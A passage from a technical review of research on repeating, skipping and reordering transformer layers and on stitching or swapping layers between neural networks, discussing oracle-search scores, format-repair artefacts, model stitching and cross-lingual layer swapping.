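### A reusable operation, refinement or a lucky disturbance

Ng proposes that a block performs a complete operation and that running the block again repeats the operation. None of these experiments identified such an operation or showed that the second run applies it to the first run's result, as when doubling 5 twice gives 20. Repeating layer 33 alone produced a gain, a wide range of windows were useful, and repeating layers one at a time also worked. These results all count against the stronger claim that the layers work only as whole blocks.

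Lys and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, prefer the idea that the middle layers all gradually refine the same estimate, and that repeating them refines it further. This fits with models tolerating reversed and shuffled layers, and it explains why small steps are safer than large ones. But if the middle layers were interchangeable, replacing them with copies of the centre layer should not have been worse than leaving them out. Repeated refinement should also settle on an answer. Chen and colleagues tried mathematical methods that speed up such a process, but none reliably beat their simple small steps, and they concluded that the repeated block doesn't settle in any useful sense.

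A third possibility is that repetition only disturbs the model. A small disturbance will change some answers where the model's top choices were nearly tied, and anyone who tries enough disturbances will find one that corrects more answers than it spoils. Lys and colleagues traced the stream for one input and found that the repeated passes caused only a small deviation from its usual course. As a control, they replaced the effect of the repeat with random noise of the same size, which generally did worse than repetition and often worse than no change. This is some evidence that repetition does more than disturb the model, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error. Random noise is also a weak control, for the same reason as the random maps in Saha and colleagues' study. Adding the output of an unrelated layer, scaled to the same size, would be a harder test.

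A repeat can look useful without improving the model's reasoning in two known ways. One is by making an overconfident model less certain. Sukthanker and Cameron found a loop in Qwen3-1.7B that reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 17.1%, but softening the unmodified model's probabilities reduced it by 27.4%. When they softened both versions, perplexity was 12.2% worse with the loop than without it. The model also scored 59.2% on MATH-500 with the loop and 68.2% without it. Softening doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't explain higher accuracy when the model always picks its top answer.

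Skipping or repeating layers can also raise scores by correcting the format of a model's answers. In one experiment in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a single fixed program of layers raised scores by getting the model to answer in the form the test required. Ng's 9.5-point gain from one layer might have a similar cause, since that layer barely affected arithmetic.

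Most plausibly, the middle layers do different work in a common format, and each can handle input that is slightly off, so some of them can run twice without harm and occasionally with a benefit. The gains from small steps, around one point, are too small to show whether the repetition is refinement or a helpful disturbance. Ng's larger gains show that repetition can help, but not that the repeated layers form a module.

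### The cost of a repeat

Repeating layers takes more time but no extra memory for weights. A model with N layers that repeats m of them makes (N + m)/N times as many layer passes per token. Sukthanker and Cameron's loop for Qwen3-8B raises the number of passes from 36 to 45, or 25%. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school maths problems and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and took about a third longer than the looped model.

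Sukthanker and Cameron also briefly trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with a loop and one without. The two scored within a point of each other on every benchmark, so light training provided most of the improvement that the loop had added before training. In later experiments, they fine-tuned models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion weights, using loops from the start. Only the smallest beat an identically trained model without a loop.

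A fixed repeat is therefore mainly useful when memory is limited but a longer running time is acceptable. It adds the same amount of computation to every question, including those the model would have answered correctly in a single pass.

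## Choosing a different program of layers for each input

Li and colleagues look for a separate program of layers for each question, rather than using one fixed repeat for all of them. A program might skip a few layers for an easy question and repeat some for a hard one. They treat the layers as a library of functions that a program can call as often as needed.

### Programs as compositions of functions

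In a model with D layers, layer i is a function fᵢ that turns one state of the residual stream into the next. A program π = (i₁, i₂, …, i_K) runs K layers, each on the output of the one before:

F_π(x) = f_{i_K}( … f_{i₂}( f_{i₁}(x) ) … )

Suppose a toy model has three layers that act on a single number. Layer 0 adds 1, layer 1 doubles and layer 2 subtracts 3. For x = 5, the standard forward pass (0, 1, 2) gives 9, the program (0, 1, 1, 2) gives 21 and the program (0, 2) gives 3. Li and colleagues call a program valid for an input if it produces the correct answer, for whatever reason, so (0, 1, 1, 2) is valid here if the right answer is 21.

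The definition allows layers in any order, but in practice the programs only skip or repeat blocks of up to four neighbouring layers, so they cannot produce most orders.

### Searching with the correct answer in hand

Even these limited edits allow many programs. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, there are 276 ways to skip a block or repeat it once, and more than 30,000 ways to combine two such edits. Li and colleagues explore the possible programs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game software.

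The search starts from the standard forward pass and grows a tree in which each branch adds an edit. It moves down the tree by choosing the program with the highest score, adds a new edit, runs the model with the resulting program and compares the answer with the correct one. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The search adds this result to the record of the new program and of every program on the path that led to it. The score is:

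score = R/v + c · √(ln V / v) − λ · |π|/D

Here v is the number of times the search has visited a program, R is how many of those visits ended in a correct answer, V is the total number of runs so far, and |π| is the program's length. The first term favours programs that have worked, the second favours programs the search has rarely tried, and the third penalises long ones. The constants c and λ set the weights of the second and third terms.

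With c = √2, λ = 5 and V = 20, a program of 36 layers with two successes in four visits scores 0.5 + 1.22 − 5 = −3.28. A program of 34 layers that failed on its only visit scores 0 + 2.45 − 4.72 = −2.27. The search therefore picks the second program, because it is shorter and has had fewer visits.

Li and colleagues tested four models on DART-Math, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They prompted the models to give only the final answer. The table shows the share of questions for which Qwen3-8B had a valid program, depending on which edits the search could use.

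| Level | Standard forward pass | Skips only | Repeats only | Skips and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 42.3% | 67.1% | 70.3% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 36.9% | 41.9% | 68.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 8.6% | 18.7% | 22.5% | 44.2% |

The other three models showed the same pattern, with repeats more useful than skips and the combination best on every level.

Many of the valid programs were short. Of the questions the models already answered correctly, 71.9% had a valid program with fewer layer runs than the standard forward pass. For 34.0% of the questions the models first got wrong, a shorter program gave the correct answer. The edits were also small, since 57.7% of the blocks in valid programs were single layers and few blocks ran more than twice.

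### Why these scores overstate ability

The jump from 42.3% to 92.4% comes from an oracle search, which checks each program against the correct answer and succeeds if any of them matches. The 92.4% is therefore an upper bound on what Qwen3-8B could achieve if someone always picked the right program. Because the search needs the correct answer, it can't be used to solve new questions, and Li and colleagues use it only as a diagnostic tool.

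An oracle score can also be high when none of the programs is any good. Suppose 50 programs each have an independent 5% chance of giving the right answer. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so at least one is right about 92% of the time. The search code that Li and colleagues later released makes 100 attempts per question. Real programs are not independent, since they share most of their layers and many of their mistakes, so we can't use this calculation to work out how much of the 92.4% is luck. But it shows that we can't rule out luck from the score alone.

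On multiple-choice questions with ten options, oracle search would score 100% with a program that always answers A, another that always answers B, and so on through J, whatever the questions were. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues found a similar result in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a reproduction of the study. They ran a similar search with Qwen3-8B on all 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, most of which have ten options. For 99.2% of the questions, they found a valid program other than the standard forward pass.

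They then shuffled the answer options. The standard forward pass scored 42.2% before the shuffle and 41.9% after it. On 6,866 questions that the standard forward pass got wrong and the search had corrected, the accuracy of the correcting programs fell from 94.2% to 17.7%. Most of these programs had evidently picked the right option by its position, not its content. For example, skipping layers 20 to 23 made the model answer C on 76% of a held-out set of questions.

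This shortcut isn't available for maths problems with written answers, but many of those answers are small whole numbers, which a modified model could hit by chance. A useful comparison would be to sample 100 or 200 answers from the unmodified model and count how often at least one is right. Neither study reports this for more than five answers.

### Predicting a program without the answer

A usable method has to choose the program before anyone knows the answer, and with much less compute than the full search, which took about a day on 32 data-centre GPUs. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict a program from the text of the question.

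The predictor first passes the question through a separate language model, whose weights stay fixed, to get a list of numbers for each token. It also has a learned list of numbers for each layer of the main model. An attention step adds information from the question to each layer's list. A small transformer then combines information across these lists, so that the decision for one layer can depend on the others.

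The predictor uses each layer's final list to estimate whether a new segment starts there and whether to skip, keep or repeat that segment. Segments have at most four layers, and a repeated segment runs twice. For instance, a predictor for a six-layer model might divide it into (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5), then keep the first segment, repeat the second and skip the third. The main model would then run the program (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3). Because the choices for different segments can interact, a brief search ranks several combinations by estimated probability, and the main model runs the top-ranked one.

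The predictor is trained on questions paired with valid programs from the oracle search. If a question has a valid program shorter than the standard forward pass, the standard forward pass counts for less in training. The predictor has about 2.1 million weights, at most 0.06% as many as the main model, and adds about 0.8% to the time of one forward pass.

On the easiest maths level, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 54.6% with the predictor's first choice. The unmodified model scored 51.1% with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and 48.9% with sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. This level had only 141 test questions, so the scores correspond to 77, 72 and 69 correct answers. The lead over greedy decoding was also small on the other levels, at 0.8 to 2.8 points.

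Other models appeared to gain much more. Qwen2.5-3B went from 17.7% to 46.1% on the easiest level, and Qwen3-8B went from 30.6% to 42.7% on the second. Although Li and colleagues trained the predictor only on maths, it also raised scores on MMLU-Pro in subjects such as law and history.

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. LLaMA-3.2-3B's pass@5, averaged over the five levels, was 51.2% with the predictor's top five programs and 43.8% with five random samples. Like an oracle score, pass@5 requires knowing the correct answer to identify which attempt succeeded.

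The reported time savings are harder to interpret. With the predictor, a 24-layer version of Qwen ran an average of 23.3 layers on the easiest level, and its running time fell by 17%. One layer takes about 13 milliseconds, so running 0.7 fewer layers should save about 9 milliseconds, but the measured saving was 62 milliseconds. Most of the saving must have another cause, perhaps shorter answers.

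### What a second team could reproduce

Westerhoff and colleagues tested the same four models as well as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B. The original search code was not public, so they wrote their own from the description in the paper. Li and colleagues did not answer two emails sent in July and August 2026, but they released the code after Westerhoff and colleagues asked for it in a public comment on the paper's review page. They did not release the programs their search had found, and they don't appear to have responded publicly to the reproduction's findings.

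Most of the search results held up. Combining skips and repeats beat using either alone on all six models and at all five levels. In five of the models, most questions with a valid program had one shorter than the standard forward pass, and harder questions needed repeats more often.

The size of the edits depended on the search. With the original code, 70% to 81% of the edited blocks were a single layer, compared with 21% to 46% with Westerhoff and colleagues' own search. The original code can edit several layers at once only in its first step, so it produces many single-layer edits. The preference for small blocks is therefore weak evidence about how the models divide into parts.

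### Repairing the format of the answer

The predictor's gains did not hold up in the same way. The original prompt asked for the final answer inside a marker for boxed formulas, with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. The models could write at most 50 tokens. When Westerhoff and colleagues used this prompt on their own set of questions, 43.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained the placeholder instead of an answer. In 99.5% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B started explaining its reasoning and ran out of tokens before giving a boxed answer. The grader counted all these responses as wrong.

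Westerhoff and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the question "What is 1+1?" with its answer in the right format. The table compares this example's effect with the predictor's on the easiest level. The first two score columns are the original results, and the last comes from Westerhoff and colleagues' reconstruction of the same test questions.

| Model | Unmodified, original prompt | Predictor, original prompt | Unmodified, one worked example |
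|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 61.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 48.2% | 53.9% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 51.1% | 54.6% | 51.8% |

For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, adding 1+1 to the prompt did more than choosing a program for each question.

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained new predictors with the original search and prompt. These improved accuracy only for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, and only on questions where the unmodified model had failed to give a usable answer. Applying a single program to every question worked better. On Qwen2.5-3B's easiest level, it gained 34 to 43 points in three runs, compared with 1 to 7 for the predictor. With the worked example in the prompt, neither method improved any model.

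Rearranging layers can fix the format of a model's answers, as it did for Qwen3-32B. Even with the worked example, this model often began to reason and hit the limit of 50 tokens. A fixed program made it give its answer first, which raised its accuracy on the fourth level from 16.6% to 33.4%. But when Westerhoff and colleagues let the unmodified model write up to 1,024 tokens, it scored 70.6%. Stopping the model from reasoning had helped only because the 50-token limit left it no room to reason.

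The original results show signs of the same problem. On physics questions from MMLU-Pro, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 19.0% unmodified, 39.0% with the predictor, and 47.7% with MindSkip, an older method that only skips layers. But MindSkip also reduced the model's score on simple arithmetic problems from 78.4% to 9.0%. Such a damaging change is unlikely to have more than doubled the model's ability in physics, so the physics scores probably reflect how the model gave its answers. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters directly, without requiring a written answer, none of their predictors improved MMLU-Pro scores.

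LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B rarely made these formatting mistakes, so there was little to repair, and Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce the original gains on either model. The rise from 51.1% to 54.6% therefore remains unexplained.

### Why the predictor falls back on the standard order

With the prompt, questions and search all taken from Westerhoff and colleagues, the predictor ranked the standard forward pass first on every test question for all six models, although that pass made up only 2.4% to 7.1% of the programs in its training data.

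The likely reason is that the predictor learns an average. Suppose a question has ten valid programs for a ten-layer model, and each skips a different layer. Each layer is kept by nine of the ten programs, so the best guess for every layer is "keep". A predictor that makes the best guess for each layer therefore produces the standard forward pass, which is not one of the ten programs. In the real training data, between 80% and 90% of the labels were "keep".

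The original search produced different training data because it restarted its random number generator from the same point for every question, so it tried the same early edits each time. In a test on Qwen3-8B's easiest level, one program was valid for 60.7% of the questions. When Westerhoff and colleagues used a different starting point for each question, the most common valid program covered 0.9%. Predictors trained on the original search didn't learn to match programs to questions. They mostly alternated between the standard forward pass and one dominant edit, except for LLaMA-3.2-3B, where they nearly always chose the standard forward pass.

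Westerhoff and colleagues tried to make their predictor choose "keep" less often by giving more weight to the rarer labels. With the strongest weighting, the predictor changed the program on 62.2% of Qwen3-8B's easiest test questions. These changes corrected 4 wrong answers but made 102 correct answers wrong, and accuracy fell from 48.2% to 28.6%.

### A short menu of programs

Some of the programs found by the search solve more than one question. For each model and level, Westerhoff and colleagues ranked all programs by how many questions they had solved during the search, then ran the top 100 on every question. At least one of the 100 was right on 72% of questions, averaged over models and levels, compared with 28% for the standard forward pass alone. When they ranked the programs on some questions and tested them on others, the figure was 71%.

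This is a pass@100 score, so it has the same weakness as the oracle search. A fairer comparison gives the unmodified model an equal number of attempts. The top five programs solved 43% of the held-out questions, while five random samples from the unmodified model solved 37%. The menu did better on every model and level.

Rearranging layers is therefore a slightly better way to get varied answers than sampling, at least when the model must answer immediately. This could help where a computer can check the answers, as with code that has to pass tests. Otherwise someone still has to pick the right answer out of five. Each program on the menu solved a somewhat different set of questions, but none solved clearly more than the standard forward pass, apart from those that repaired the format in Qwen3-32B.

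The predictor's lower-ranked choices also varied little from question to question. On Qwen3-8B's easiest level, its top five programs solved 60.5% of questions, compared with 54.0% for five samples. But the top-five lists for all 500 test questions drew on only about eight programs, so most of this gain came from trying varied programs, not from matching programs to questions. In the version for MMLU-Pro, the predictor's five programs solved 62.5% of questions, while the standard forward pass combined with the fixed answers A, B, C and D would have solved 62.8%.

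### Undoing one edit

Westerhoff and colleagues also examined programs that corrected a wrong answer with two or more edits. They undid one edit at a time and checked whether the answer was still right. For example, if a program skips layer 10 and repeats layers 20 and 21, they would test one version that only repeats layers 20 and 21 and another that only skips layer 10. They had results for about 18,000 of these multi-edit programs in each of three search runs.

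Undoing one edit made the answer wrong again in 45% of cases for Qwen3-32B and 67% for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with the other models in between. Question difficulty made little difference in five of the six models.

This fragility has two possible explanations. The edits might be steps that work together, like lines in an ordinary computer program, where deleting a necessary one breaks the result. Or the model might have been close to the right answer, and this particular combination of edits happened to be enough to correct it. A test of which wrong answers the programs correct favours the second explanation. Westerhoff and colleagues had another language model judge whether each wrong answer was related to the correct one, for example by having a similar value or differing only in sign. The search corrected 63.7% of the related answers and 40.6% of the unrelated ones. They conclude that the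 programs mostly make small adjustments when the model has nearly reached the right answer.

### Are layers reusable functions?

Mathematically, every layer is a function, and any list of layers defines a composition. A stronger claim is that a layer performs a useful operation wherever it runs in the sequence, so a new arrangement can solve a problem that the standard one can't.

The search adds to the evidence that models tolerate skipped and repeated layers. The 71.9% figure also comes from an oracle search, but it is less suspect than the corrections because the model could already answer these questions and the shorter program only had to preserve the answer.

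There is little evidence for the stronger claim. As with fixed repeats, nobody has identified an operation that a second run of a layer repeats. The useful programs were largely the same for all questions at a given level, many gains came from changing the answer's format or letter, and no predictor learned which question needed which program. These results fit better with the idea of lucky disturbances.

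This doesn't rule out reusable layers. The predictor uses only the text of the question and chooses the whole program before the main model starts. A method that chose one layer at a time based on the model's activity might do better. Training on programs that failed would also help, because current predictors learn only from programs that worked.

### Training a model to order its own layers

The layers in all these experiments learned to work in one fixed order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model from the start to choose its own order. The first and last few layers stay in place. Between them, a small router repeatedly picks the next layer from a shared library, and it can use a layer several times or not at all. A typical model with 360 million weights has four fixed layers, then 16 choices from the library, then four more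 fixed layers.

Attention compares numbers computed for one token with numbers computed for earlier ones. If each token had its own order of layers, these numbers could come from different layers, which compute them in different formats. Rahmani and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they divide the text into windows of neighbouring tokens and choose one layer for each window. Attention in the middle of the model stays within a window, but the boundaries shift from step to step so that information can move across them. With windows of four tokens, for example, tokens 0 to 3 form a window at one step and tokens 2 to 5 at the next.

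The router picks a layer using only earlier windows, because later text doesn't exist yet when the model is generating text. For the first window, it uses the first token and a learned list of numbers for that step. The model multiplies each chosen layer's addition to the residual stream by the probability the router gave that layer, so training can adjust the router together with the rest of the model.

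This flexibility has not made the models clearly more accurate. A version with a billion weights scored 50.3% on easy science questions, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary transformer with a similarly limited attention range. On a test of everyday common sense, it scored 31.2% and the transformer scored 31.3%. The new design also ended training with a slightly higher error than a mixture of experts.

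The order of the layers, however, reflects the input. When Rahmani and colleagues trained a model on ten languages, it used many of the same layers for different languages but ran them in different orders. The orders were similar for languages written in the Latin alphabet.

Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether the order controls what the model does. They trained one model to solve sudoku puzzles with five strategies and another to solve mazes with five search algorithms. The maze algorithms all wrote their steps as a list of visited cells and differed only in the order of the visits. During training, only the router received a label naming the strategy. Afterwards, they worked out the router's typical choices for each strategy. They removed the label, gave the model new puzzles and forced it to use those choices. The model followed the intended strategy and reached the correct solution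 almost every time.

This is much clearer evidence of control than any program found by the oracle search, because one sequence of layers produces one recognisable behaviour on puzzles the model was not trained on. But the training set-up partly guaranteed the result. Only the router received the label, so the strategy could affect the rest of the model only through the choice of layers. The forced path also fixed how strongly each layer contributed, so the order of the layers may not be the only cause of the behaviour.

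Each layer also receives learned adjustments that depend on its step in the sequence, so the same layer can behave differently when chosen third than when chosen tenth. The forced paths came from the router's usual choices for strategies it was trained on. A harder test of recomposition would be to write a new sequence by hand for a strategy missing from the training data and see whether the model carries it out.

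## Can a part of one network work in another?

Layers reordered within one model still use the format that the model learned in training. But if the first half of one network feeds the second half of another, every number passed between them has to mean the same thing in both halves, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Pan and Rajan largely avoided this problem because their digit and letter modules passed nothing to one another.

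### Two correct networks that can't swap halves

Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Network A has two hidden neurons, relu(x) and relu(−x), and outputs the first minus the second, which always equals x. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order and outputs the second minus the first, which also equals x. The table shows what happens for x = 3.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Output weights | Output |
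|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 1, −1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 3) | −1, 1 | 3 |
| First layer of A, second layer of B | (3, 0) | −1, 1 | −3 |

The joined network computes −x, although both halves come from networks that make no mistakes. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10^89 possible orders, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights end up with the same one. They can also differ in the scale or rotation of their signals and in the patterns their neurons respond to.

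There are several ways around this. The ones below run from the most additional training to the least.

### Training networks to be compatible

In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021) split image classifiers into a feature extractor and a task head. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, two collections of small photographs that share nine classes. When they joined each extractor to the other network's head, accuracy on the shared classes was 10.6%, no better than guessing.

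They then trained both networks again with an extra, shared head. Because this head had to work with both extractors, it pushed them towards the same format. The exchanged parts reached 65.8% when the shared head classified images into the nine common classes, and 50.1% when it only predicted how far an image had been rotated, which works even without common classes. Using both heads and starting both networks from the same random weights gave 76.7%, compared with 85.6% for intact networks on their own tasks. The compatible networks lost no accuracy on those tasks.

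The parts can come from different architectures. Gygli and colleagues trained three kinds of extractor with one common head on five classes. They then trained the head on five more classes using only one of the extractors, and moved the head to the other two. Both combinations got about 92% right on all ten classes, although neither extractor had been trained on the five new classes.

The drawback is that someone has to plan for the exchange early. The rotation head gave only 19.7% when the two networks started from different pretrained weights instead of different random ones, so networks that have already learned separate formats are harder to make compatible.

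### Training a connector

Model stitching leaves both networks unchanged and trains a small layer between them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, introduced it to test whether two image networks capture the same information. If S is the network that supplies the early layers (the sender), R the one that supplies the late layers (the receiver) and c the connector, the stitched network computes:

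R_late( c( S_early(x) ) )

In the example above, c only needs to swap two numbers.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error. They used a simple connector, which in convolutional networks mixes the outputs of different kernels at each position but can't move information between positions. For pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points wherever the networks were joined. It was at most 5 points when one network had learned its features without labels. The penalty could also be negative, as when early layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000.

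As a control, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender. The penalty was high, especially when the networks were joined at a late layer, which shows that the connector couldn't learn the whole task by itself.

A low penalty shows that the receiver can do the task with the sender's signals after a simple conversion. Bansal and colleagues also infer that well-trained networks learn similar internal representations, but later experiments make this doubtful. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues got high accuracy by connecting late layers of one small network to much earlier layers of another, whose usual input should be quite different. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports a relative drop in accuracy of only 3% when a receiver with random weights, meant for pictures of faces, was given features from an ImageNet network.

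In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) connected receivers to signals unrelated to the receivers' original task and trained the connector on the new task.

| Signals sent | What the receiver was trained on | Accuracy on the new task | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of plain coloured patches | Handwritten digits | 100% | 99.0% |
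| Clusters of random noise | ImageNet photographs | 100% | 76.1% |
| Features of photographs from ten classes | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |

The last two rows show joins late in the network. Joins near the start failed, with only 4.8% accuracy for the noise.

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching works when the sender's signals form well-separated clusters. Suppose all signals for red lie near one point and all signals for green lie near another. The connector only has to move the first point to where the receiver outputs "0" and the second to where it outputs "1". A linear map can do this for ten clusters if their centres point in independent directions. They also stitched a digit network to itself and trained the connector to make every output one digit too high. This worked well in the later layers, so a connector can change what a signal means as well as its format.

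The untrained sender doesn't rule this out, because its signals don't form such clean clusters. Other researchers have proposed stricter tests. One is to train the connector only to reproduce the activity that the receiver's own early layers would have produced for the same input. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares this with training the connector on the task. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) inserts the same kind of connector into each original network to measure how much the extra layer adds by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the misleading results to the fact that ordinary stitching ignores which input changes each network is insensitive to.

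### Connectors between language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained connectors by matching activity, without using the models' errors at predicting text. The models in each pair came from the same family but differed in size. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better) for each model alone and for the two joined models.

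| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller first, then larger | Larger first, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All the joined models could still predict text, which is good evidence that the two formats are related. But each was worse than both of the models it was made from, though only barely for GPT-2 small followed by medium. Chen, Merullo and colleagues call the smaller model the bottleneck. That can't be the whole explanation, because a bottleneck alone would leave the joined model about as good as the smaller one.

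They also moved single directions between the two Gemma models. Adding one of these directions to the residual stream makes a model answer in a particular language. The moved directions worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others.

Where the networks are joined also matters. *KLAS* (2026) joins the early blocks of a Llama model with one billion weights to the later blocks of one with three billion. Choosing blocks that make similar predictions about the next token gave better answers than choosing them by position. A score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 0.576 to 0.593 for a small joined model and from 0.631 to 0.645 for a larger one.

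### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

A connector has to be trained for each pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They run a set of example inputs, called anchors, through both networks. They then replace each input's activity with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors' activity, and pass that list between the parts. These similarities depend only on angles, so they stay the same if one network's space is a rotated, reflected or rescaled copy of the other's.

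If the anchors are x = 1 and x = −1, network A above turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and x = 3 into (3, 0). The similarities of 3 to the two anchors are therefore 1 and 0. Network B turns the anchors into (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 3 into (0, 3). The similarities are again 1 and 0 because they don't depend on the order of the neurons.

However, every other positive number also gives 1 and 0, so this description loses the size of x. The old output layers don't work with it either, since B's output weights would turn (1, 0) into −1. The second half of a network must learn to work with similarities before it can be attached to other first halves without further training.

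Moschella and colleagues tested this on product reviews, with separate language models for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. They trained a classifier on English reviews to tell good ratings from bad, then attached it to the other models, using translated reviews as matching anchors. The scores are F1, a measure similar to accuracy.

| First half | Ordinary activity | Similarities to anchors |
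|---|---|---|
| English (no exchange) | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 |

The method works better in some cases than in others. On ImageNet, four pretrained image networks scored between 72.6 and 81.9 on their own, but between 30.8 and 62.2 when parts were exchanged between them. This suggests that angles differ considerably between some networks. The method also requires knowing which anchors correspond. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a later account of the method, treats this correspondence as the condition for alignment. For two languages, establishing the correspondence requires translations or other matching texts.

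### Networks with a common ancestor

Networks that start from the same weights begin with identical formats. Gygli and colleagues found that this helps even without a common head. After exchanging parts, two networks that started from the same random weights and then trained on different collections reached 25.1%, while two that started from the same pretrained weights reached 74.3%. Fine-tuned versions of one language model have a similar advantage because pretraining has already fixed most of the format.

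In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) combined skill in mathematics with skill in a language. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and other copies on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. Fine-tuning on a language mainly changed the first and last few layers, while fine-tuning on maths mainly changed the second half of the model. Resetting the first five and last two layers of the maths models to their original weights did not reduce their scores.

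They therefore kept the middle layers of a maths model and replaced the outer layers with those of a language model. They also averaged the two models' weights in the parts outside the layers and in a few layers at each boundary, although the averaging at the boundaries made no significant difference. The merged model needed no further training. The table shows average scores on school maths problems in each language. The last column shows scores for one fixed choice of layers, while the weight-averaging column shows scores for the best of several versions.

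| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | Maths model | Weight averaging | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The models merged by swapping did better than both parent models in Swahili and Telugu, so they combined two skills. In Bengali and Japanese, they did worse than the maths model alone. Fine-tuning a single model on both sets of data gave 32.1 in Swahili, almost the same as swapping.

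*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) repeated the test with four models in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Layer swapping had the highest average score, 21.5%, but the gains were small. The original models scored 19.0%, and fine-tuning on mixed data scored 20.4%.

They also tried training only the layers that the merged model would keep. This gave a worse result, 20.4%, even though those layers had never adapted to layers that were later removed. Training layers that one later discards can therefore improve the ones that remain.

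### Moving the middle layers of a reasoning model

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the method to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili, using about 10 billion tokens for each. For comparison, they trained other copies to reason in English about questions asked in one of the other five languages, which usually works better than reasoning in the language of the question.

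They then moved ten middle layers, 13 to 22, from the English model into each of the others, except that for Chinese they moved only layers 13 to 20. Fine-tuning had changed the weights in layers 13 to 22 in similar directions for all six languages. The scores are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

| Language | Reasons in that language | Same, with English middle layers | Reasons in English |
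|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The models with English layers still reasoned in their own language. Lasbordes and colleagues chose the layers by their results on the French benchmarks, so the French gain somewhat overstates the benefit. They reused the same choice of layers for German, Spanish and Swahili, so the gains in those languages are better evidence.

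Some swaps failed. Moving layers after layer 22 made the French model stop reasoning in French. Moving layers 13 to 22 caused about 60% of the Chinese model's reasoning to switch to English partway through, so the researchers used a shorter block. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) examines where fine-tuning changed the weights and similarly concludes that one fixed choice of layers may not suit every language.

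The French model did not improve when its middle layers came from the German or Chinese model instead of the English one. It scored 72.1 or 72.3, almost exactly its original 72.4. Since the score didn't collapse, the foreign layers evidently worked in the French model. The lack of improvement also makes it unlikely that the English layers helped merely by disturbing the model.

### When exchange works

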